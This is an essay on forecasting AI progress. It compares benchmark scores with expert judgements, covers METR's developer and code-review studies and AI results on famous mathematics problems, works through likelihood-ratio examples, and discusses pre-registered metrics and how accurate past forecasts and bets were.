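Experts can judge what a system has done better than they can predict what it will do. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt was asked in early 2026 to describe the hardest problem that AI could solve. He took the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as a pretty good baseline. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open since 1946. Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were no more accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz's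 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a prediction that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, made 35 days before the proof. Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus still predicted 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of its users rarely update their numbers.

Tao knows far more about the Riemann hypothesis than almost anyone, but a forecast of this kind also requires knowledge of unreleased models, which few mathematicians have. Mathematicians are in a much better position to judge finished work, because a referee can read the whole argument and doesn't need to guess how quickly AI is improving. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published referee reports on the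 answers.

A single demonstration proves that something is possible, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed again. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) accordingly treats AI's results in research mathematics as an existence proof. If a system has a 1% chance of solving a certain kind of problem, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, and the developer can publish only that success. The low success rate hardly matters in mathematics, where a program can check the proofs and discard the failures with little effort, but it matters a great deal for legal advice, because somebody would have to read all 300 answers.

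Demonstrations also rarely have a clear stopping rule. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had AI agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. On an Epoch AI podcast, the benchmark developer Tom Adamczewski said his impression was that Carlini had stopped mostly on gut feeling, when trying to improve the compiler further seemed to be introducing bugs. A larger budget might have produced a much better compiler or none at all, so a single demonstration can understate a system's abilities as easily as exaggerate them.

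Field outcomes, such as sales or the number of security holes found, are closest to what most forecasts are about, but they are slow to appear and have many causes. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that most of the extra security holes disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of software, are credited to AI. In Firefox and Microsoft products, holes credited to AI account for only a small share of the rise. Databases of holes that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known holes. Someone who wanted to show that AI had transformed computer security could accurately cite the count of known holes, and a sceptic could just as accurately cite the count of exploited ones.

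Adamczewski admitted that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would reach 50% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, he would have expected far larger economic effects than followed. He also cited GDPval, a set of tasks from many professions that OpenAI had presented as an early sign of automation. Scores became very high without a matching change in productivity statistics. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that people had expected too much. A high score on GPQA shows that a system can answer self-contained science questions like those in the test, and it is risky to infer more than that.

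Burnham's rule is safe, but as Adamczewski objected, it is hard to say which other tasks are similar enough. For the same reason, scores and judgements are harder to separate than they seem. Human graders score both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, they decide whether the customer would probably accept the result. At the time of the podcast, AI had nearly saturated GDPval, but its work on the freelance jobs was often far from acceptable. Both scores are counts of human judgements, and they differ mainly because the tasks differ.

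### Developers who felt faster

METR tested users' reports about their own productivity in a randomised trial. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

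The trial is often cited as evidence that AI makes programmers slower, but it is decent evidence of that only for experts who used early-2025 tools on familiar code. Its more lasting lesson is that if developers say they are faster whether or not they are, their saying so is weak evidence of a speed-up. Adamczewski applied this to his own work. When Burnham pressed him on how much AI sped it up, he mentioned METR's research and said he felt very uncertain before guessing a factor of two.

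METR's follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In results published in February 2026, the ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thought that both results probably understated the benefit.

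Its reason was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part at all. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, reducing the total from ten hours to eight. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will show no effect.

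So a careful measurement can go wrong because of the thing it is trying to measure. Developers who turned down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI must value the tools, though perhaps because the tools make work more pleasant rather than faster. If METR had reported only the percentages, readers would have missed these refusals, which are some of the best evidence in the study.

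### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can also give a misleading picture of the code that developers produce with AI. In another study, published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified and judge whether they would accept them. The benchmark marks a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests.

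Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark. Some of the code was badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some did not solve the problem properly. On average, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, so a system that scored 60% would have had about 36% of its solutions accepted.

Maintainers are not a perfect standard either. METR also showed them human-written solutions that the projects had adopted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore measured the AI acceptance rate relative to the human rate, so 34% would count as 50%. Without this adjustment, disagreements that maintainers also have with one another would have lowered the AI systems' scores.

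Unlike human developers, the systems had one attempt each and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest dated from 2025. The study is therefore weak evidence about what current systems can do with a little feedback, but much stronger evidence about what a SWE-bench score means. A constant gap of 24 points would mostly delay the forecast date. METR saw some signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than the scores, which would be worse, but the evidence was thin.

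### Counting solved problems in mathematics

In software, the people who examined the work closely were less impressed than the scores suggested. Mathematics in 2026 is a harder case, because the results are extraordinary by any measure, but many of the best mathematicians object to what people infer from them.

Some of the counts are nearly worthless. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can put an AI agent to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* (Tom's Guide) explains that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences and were not famous. The site checks proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, but in some cases agents had proved a mistranslated version of the original problem. Counts from a carefully kept list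 can also mislead. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that a few of these had been solved years before the list was updated.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of the computing power that ChatGPT Pro subscribers use.

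The 372 results came from about 9% of the problems that OpenAI posed, whereas an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. A success rate depends as much on the choice of problems as on the model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI released no data on which problems its agents failed to solve. Those failures matter for predicting what AI will solve next, because a pattern in them would show what it still can't do, but they don't matter for whether AI can solve major open problems.

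#### The 100 most-discussed problems

A fixed list of problems avoids this, because the unsolved ones stay on it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

djbinder published the analysis on 2 December, after the results were known, so the choice of ranking, the cut-off at 100 and the six-month window could all reflect them. The ranking does have some protection. Mathematicians wrote most of the papers that mention these problems long before anyone knew which ones AI would solve, and a count of mentions leaves less room for taste than a personal list of important problems would. The weak point is that a solution attracts papers. If the ranking includes papers from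 the autumn of 2026, some problems may have entered the top 100 because AI had solved them. Repeating the count with papers from before 2026 only would remove this doubt.

Retrospective selection is unlikely to change the conclusion, because it mostly distorts small effects and this one is very large. The record rate of four solutions a year is two per six months, so 32 in six months is 16 times the record. If half of the 32 were listed only because of the attention they received afterwards, the remaining 16 would still be eight times the record. Luck in choosing the window can't explain the result either. If solutions arrived at random at the record rate, the chance of 32 in a given six months would be less than one in $10^{26}$. Solutions can come in clusters, so the exact figure means little, but a search through a million lists and windows would not produce such a result by accident.

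A second ranking has a more serious version of the same weakness. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) asks language models to compare pairs of problems by importance and combines their answers into a list. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 90 of the 500. The current edition of the list has the same date as the release, and OpenAI models are among the judges. Neither fact shows bias, and anyone can compare the list with the previous edition. But a forecaster should not treat the 90 problems and djbinder's 32 as two independent findings, since many of the same proofs may well count towards both.

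The Riemann hypothesis avoids these problems because people had singled it out decades before. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. A critic could say that AI's earlier successes were on famous problems that happened to suit it, but that objection does not work for a problem chosen in advance.

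These counts don't show how much of the work AI did alone. djbinder's count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, says he guided Claude to the right setting before it got ahead of him. The counts also cover a heavily targeted set of problems. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a published list of open problems a bullseye painted on a field. Progress on the 100 most famous problems may therefore be faster than progress on the obscure ones that most mathematicians spend their days on, because AI companies want the publicity. Contrary to a common suspicion, AI does not seem to be succeeding mainly by searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of humans' over the past decade.

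#### Solutions as a proxy for understanding

In September 2026, before most of these results, a group of Fields medallists published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Revue21's *Maths et IA* counts 25 of them and Hindustan Times 28. More than 8,000 other mathematicians later signed. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real aim, understanding, and that companies using open problems as a benchmark could close off lines of research without producing new ideas.

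The letter is an unusually clear complaint about a metric from the people who know most about what it is supposed to measure. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of understanding because people could hardly solve one without it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are pretty sure that a proof would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. A computer has verified all 17 million lines of Lean in Alpöge's proof, but mathematicians will need months to find out what it teaches them. Woit argues more bluntly in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, and that OpenAI exploited this by grabbing as much of that credit as it could.

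However, there is some evidence that mathematicians can understand and build on AI results. After OpenAI's model disproved the 1946 conjecture in May, human researchers took only a week to adapt its main technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder, so they must have understood some of it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do all sorts of new things with them.

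The letter therefore leaves the count of 32 unchanged, but it affects what a forecaster can infer from that count. The count is close to a direct measurement of AI's ability to find proofs, so the letter hardly matters for a forecast of that ability. Automating AI research also involves deciding what is worth studying, so a forecaster predicting that has good reason, given the letter, to want other evidence, such as METR's judgement tasks or the companies' records of their own researchers' work. Some of the medallists' concern is about what mathematics is for, which no measurement of AI could settle.

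### Combining evidence that conflicts

A forecaster who has both a score and a contrary report can use both, starting by turning the report's claim into a question that somebody could check. For example, "AI does not produce understanding" could become "Within a year of the Riemann proof, will mathematicians publish a paper that uses its method on a different problem?" This question is narrower than the claim, and people who accept the claim may say that it misses the point, but they can then suggest a better question.

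Next, the forecaster estimates a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how probable the evidence would be if the answer were yes, divided by how probable it would be if the answer were no. The ratio depends on how the evidence reached the reader, just as a chart is weaker evidence if someone picked it as the smoothest of ten. An enthusiastic report from a company's launch event would appear whether the answer was yes or no, so its ratio is close to 1 however sincere the speaker is. If several reports rest on the same source, the later ones add little evidence. The forecaster then multiplies the starting odds by the ratios.

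Suppose a developer announces a system that is "as good as a professional software engineer". A forecaster turns this into a question: would the maintainers of ten named projects accept at least half of the system's solutions to 100 tasks drawn at random from their backlogs? The forecaster puts the odds of a yes at 1:1 before seeing any evidence.

The system scores 90% on a public benchmark that uses automated tests. The forecaster puts the probability of a score this high at 0.9 if the answer is yes. They put it at 0.45 if the answer is no, because METR found that maintainers reject much of the code that passes automated tests. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.45, or 2.

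A respected engineer then uses the system for a week and reports that most of its code was unusable. Good engineers can be hard to please, and this one may have picked awkward tasks, so the forecaster gives such a report a probability of 0.2 if the answer is yes and 0.6 if it is no. The ratio is 1/3, and the odds become

$$\frac{1}{1} \times 2 \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

which is a probability of 40%. The report outweighs the score here, but only just. The table shows what happens if one detail changes.

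| Change | Odds | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2:3 | 40% |
| The benchmark was private, so a high score would be less likely if the answer were no (ratio 5) | 5:3 | 63% |
| The engineer had used a year-old version by mistake (ratio 1) | 2:1 | 67% |
| A second engineer independently reports the same | 2:9 | 18% |
| A second engineer repeats the first one's view after reading it (ratio 0.9) | 3:5 | 38% |

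All these probabilities are guesses, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others. Writing them down still shows which facts are worth checking. Finding out which version the engineer used could change the answer by 27 points, and finding out whether the second engineer ran any tests could change it by 20. Arguing about whether benchmarks or experts are more trustworthy in general would not change it.

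The calculation also depends on the question. Suppose the forecaster had asked whether the system can write code that passes the tests on well-specified tasks. A score of 90% might then be 19 times as likely if the answer were yes, while the engineer's complaint would be nearly as likely either way, with a ratio of about 0.8. The probability of a yes would be about 94%. The complaint would no longer conflict with the score, because the engineer never denied that the code passed its tests.

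## Choosing metrics in advance and scoring the forecasts

The forecaster in that example wrote the question down before seeing the benchmark score or the engineer's report. If they had seen the evidence first, they could have chosen whichever question gave the answer they preferred. Pre-specification prevents this, but only for the details that someone wrote down.

### What to write down

Suppose that in January 2026 the forecaster who used the invented benchmark Labhand wants to commit to the resulting date, December 2028. A full entry might read as follows.

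| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target capability | A system in any laboratory that can do AI research without human help |
| Metric and version | Share of the 200 tasks in Labhand 1.0 that a system completes at the first attempt |
| Test conditions | Public systems, standard scaffold, 1 million tokens per task, run by an outside evaluator |
| Data window | Best score each January from 2024 to 2026 |
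| Scale and curve | Straight line through the log-odds |
| Threshold and date | 90% by 31 December 2028 |
| Forecast | 50% |
| Scoring rule | Logarithmic score, with the evaluator deciding the outcome |
| If the test changes | Keep using version 1.0; if the evaluator withdraws it, cancel the question and record why |
| If the test saturates | Record the date and ignore later scores |
| What a yes would mean | The chance of automated AI research by 2032 rises from 30% to 40% |

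The logarithmic score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 90% forecast scores −0.15 if the event occurs and −3.3 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores −1 either way. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. Counting hits and misses doesn't have this property, because it treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast alike.

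Tests are sometimes withdrawn before forecasts can be scored. A 2025 forecasting survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April and the organisers could not score the question, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Replacement of a task set is harder to plan for. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, a prediction market based on the next year's survey, accepts a new METR task set if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at the same task length. In November METR added tasks that were longer and more open-ended, so somebody may have to judge whether an open-ended eight-hour task is comparable to the older kind. That judgment could change which answer is correct, because most of the market's possible answers are only half a month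 apart.

### Why the 2021 bets failed

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried in September 2021 to turn their disagreement into a bet. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra made the most practical offer, which was to choose a set of performance metrics and bet on whether more than a certain number would break above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on terms. Both men thought their own view fitted the world as it ordinarily is, so both would look at the same past data and predict that most trends would continue.

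Yudkowsky also expected benchmark trends to hold because developers would optimise for the scores. He thought such a metric often keeps following its trend while losing its connection to the ability people care about. A bet on the metric alone could not test whether that connection had weakened.

Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards when new algorithms arrived, but he could not say which, so he thought the disagreement would show up better across a portfolio of trends. For example, suppose Christiano gave each of 20 independent trends a 5% chance of breaking upwards and Yudkowsky gave each 15%. Both would expect any single trend not to break, but Christiano would give an 8% chance of three or more breaks across all 20, while Yudkowsky would give 60%. They would still have needed to define a break, and Yudkowsky was nervous about the definition Christiano might choose.

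Other proposals failed because only one side could win. Yudkowsky said he would concede a great deal if a company spent $10 trillion on training one model, or if fairly good programmers ordinarily earned $20 million a year. Christiano's view did not imply a date for either, so Yudkowsky had no way to win such a bet.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky guessed 40% to 65% for a machine proof before the end of the world, depending on how soon the world ended. When they next talked, Christiano said that a proof would not be very surprising, and they made no bet. Claude and Alpöge's proof in November 2026 came well before any such growth, but it would have favoured Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's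 by two to one at most. People could also have argued about whether a proof that a mathematician helped to steer was automated.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's most promising disagreement was about single innovations. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on compute. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, had been worth roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute on translation, and Yudkowsky expected further gains that large while Christiano did not. Christiano meant ideas that took little work compared with the effort already put into the problem. Yudkowsky asked how to count that work if 100 startups spent $10 billion in total and one of them found the idea, and Christiano said he would count only that startup's $100 million. Christiano expected more trouble agreeing on which measurements were established and hard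 to improve.

Christiano predicted how the argument would go if they stopped there. No metric that people were tracking would jump, Yudkowsky would point to a new application that nobody had been measuring, and Christiano would reply that it wasn't worth much.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one bet in November 2021, in an online thread about AI systems that prove theorems. Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about impressive but unprofitable demonstrations, and asked about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano first put the chance at about 1% by 2024, then at less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano then looked through ten years of exam papers and found that gold often required solving only four of the six problems, so he raised his figure to 8%. Metaculus was also at about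 8%.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano specified that an AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, but substituted problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

The two men bet credibility, which Christiano measured with the logarithmic score. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit, and no gold would earn Christiano $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, about an eighth of a bit. Christiano would have had to win about eight such bets to match one win by Yudkowsky, so he kept asking for more bets. A commenter objected that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky would be far too much when neither man had thought about the question for long. Christiano agreed that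 a much smaller update would be reasonable.

According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. Even this carefully worded bet left some ambiguity about the deadline. Both men had at some point said "end of 2025", but in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the same question, Christiano asked traders to use the stricter condition that the AI existed before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed it.

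In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, which neither model solved. The event he had given a 4% chance therefore never happened. If he had written "problem 6" instead, the only dispute about AlphaProof's solution would have been whether it met the time limit.

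Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He said he would learn little from it about trend extrapolation, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The bet therefore did not test most of what the two had been arguing about.

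The medal was also a noisy measure of ability. Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems as easy. With a harder set, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet. Epoch AI still saw progress in reliability, since the models had one submission each and made no logical errors on the five problems they solved.

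Yudkowsky's win is fair evidence that Christiano was too confident about one field. It hardly supports the idea of sudden leaps, because AlphaProof had already solved four problems in 2024, and Christiano had said beforehand that a silver medal would not surprise him.

### Which way forecasters erred

Christiano's 8% looks good beside what professional forecasters said. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these average probabilities to what later happened:

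| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four. The four results are not independent, though, because better language models caused all of them.

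The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So forecasters who underestimate AI don't necessarily underestimate technology in general. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the median forecast, which was much more accurate, didn't clearly beat it. Many of those questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such a rule.

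The roughly 420 participants in the 2025 survey were a different group, mostly junior people in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
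| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, expert mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, one was too high, two were too low and two were almost exact, so they had no common bias. The real-world forecasts missed by more, and in opposite directions. Revenue ended the year at almost twice the forecast, while public concern hardly moved and ended lower than forecast. OpenAI also raised its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

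Some of these errors came from the survey itself. The starting revenue figure used an August number for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, so even with the correct figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. OpenAI also announced its o3 model partway through the survey, which raised the starting score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and gave late entrants an advantage.

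The choice of scale also affects whether forecasters did better on benchmarks than on revenue. Measured in odds, the Cybench result was 2.8 times the forecast, a bigger miss than the factor of 1.9 on revenue. The other four benchmark forecasts were off by factors of 1.8 or less.

Cotra came third in that survey, although her guesses were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, according to her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within about two months, Planned Obsolescence (2026) described her software forecasts as much too conservative.

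The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by December. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's later figure of four hours for the same model is above all three medians.

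AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists survey questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its users. The survey resolves at the end of December.

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. *AI 2027*, a scenario from early 2025 in which AI overtakes people in 2027, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the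 predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't show who is right about the long term, because people can predict the same benchmark scores for next year but disagree about what a high score means. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

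### Ninety per cent of which code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The forecast's number and deadline make it more specific than most, but people still disagree about whether it came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public record of predictions, grades it as missed. Yet Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

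Both can be right, because Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Suppose AI writes 95% of the code at a laboratory with 1,000 programmers and 30% of the code written by 99,000 others. If everyone produces the same amount, AI writes about 31% of the total, far below the 90% threshold that the laboratory passes. The January statement also came about four months after the deadline, so it doesn't show that even Anthropic reached 90% in time.

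The word "writing" is just as unclear. If an AI generates 900 lines, and a programmer adds 100 and then deletes 500 of the AI's, the AI wrote 90% of all the lines but only 80% of those that remain. The share can also reach 90% without AI replacing any human work, for example if a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and has an AI add 900 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written. Even a clear yes would therefore have been weaker evidence that programming was being automated than a forecaster might infer from the 90% figure.

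Experienced forecasters have similar trouble. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best described events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the institute reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can be very different, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may also be almost certain that rapid progress won't happen.

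Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer, when AI was proving dozens of theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Two people who disagree would find most of these problems if they each tried to score ten imaginary outcomes before anyone made a forecast. For Amodei's forecast, one such outcome could be "95% at Anthropic, 31% worldwide".

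### Metrics that go stale or become targets

Committing to a metric for years means keeping it after better ones appear. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, experts and superforecasters said they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, because many already expected the benchmark to saturate by 2027. Systems passed the human level by the end of 2025. But if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress would rise to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' to 18%. It takes little effort to ask forecasters, before choosing a metric, which results would change their minds.

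Switching metrics also has a drawback, because part of a change in a forecast may then come from the new test rather than from AI. In early 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's new task set among the reasons, along with new models and revised estimates.

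Publishing a target can also attract effort towards it. Several participants in the 2025 survey expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because developers optimise for it, and Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise that score. The result still fell seven points short of the forecast, so such effort doesn't guarantee a fast rise. A forecaster who worries about influencing developers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the document, and release the document itself after the deadline. This proves that the document existed when the hash was published, but a forecaster could still publish 20 hashes and reveal only the best forecast.

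### Ways to reduce the damage

Using several metrics protects a forecast against the failure of any one of them. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining time horizons, private benchmarks and researchers' own reports, arguing that several imperfect signals are better than one. This is sensible, though the best numerical support is indirect. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but forecasters' errors may be more independent than those of benchmarks.

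Forecasters also need to choose the weights in advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their 65% by grouping the predictions into categories. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 24 months away would take 37 months. At 84%, it would take 29. They give a reason for preferring the lower figure, but they chose it after seeing the results.

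Publishing all these figures is a small-scale multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports the full range of results. The evidence for this method comes mainly from other fields. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, although all of them worked in good faith. A reader who saw only one team's result would not have known that other teams disagreed. Multiverse analysis is still limited because someone has to decide which choices are reasonable.

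Holding back test questions or data guards against both training to the test and fitting a curve to noise. An evaluator can keep some questions secret, or use questions that don't exist until the day of the test, as the Olympiad does. But new questions vary in difficulty from year to year, which is why the 2025 results were so uninformative. A forecaster can also hold back part of a data series, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the missing part. Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion in 2021, that betting would be easier if neither man could see the graphs and both knew only the values for 2010 and 2011. He also saw that this would be difficult because experts already know how the graphs continue.

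AI forecasters may avoid this problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes startups that wipe their systems' memory, give them only the data available at a past date, and test different instructions on questions whose answers are now known. The test would still be invalid if the underlying model had learned the answers in training.

The last remedy is a public log of every metric a forecaster considered, with the date and reason for dropping any of them. Without one, readers can't correct for selection. AI Forecast Ledger shows why the log must be complete. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and graded only one as correct. But it selects the most prominent public predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

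Medical researchers have tried something close to choosing metrics in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Ordinary care and other things also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Too few AI forecasts have resolved to make a similar comparison.
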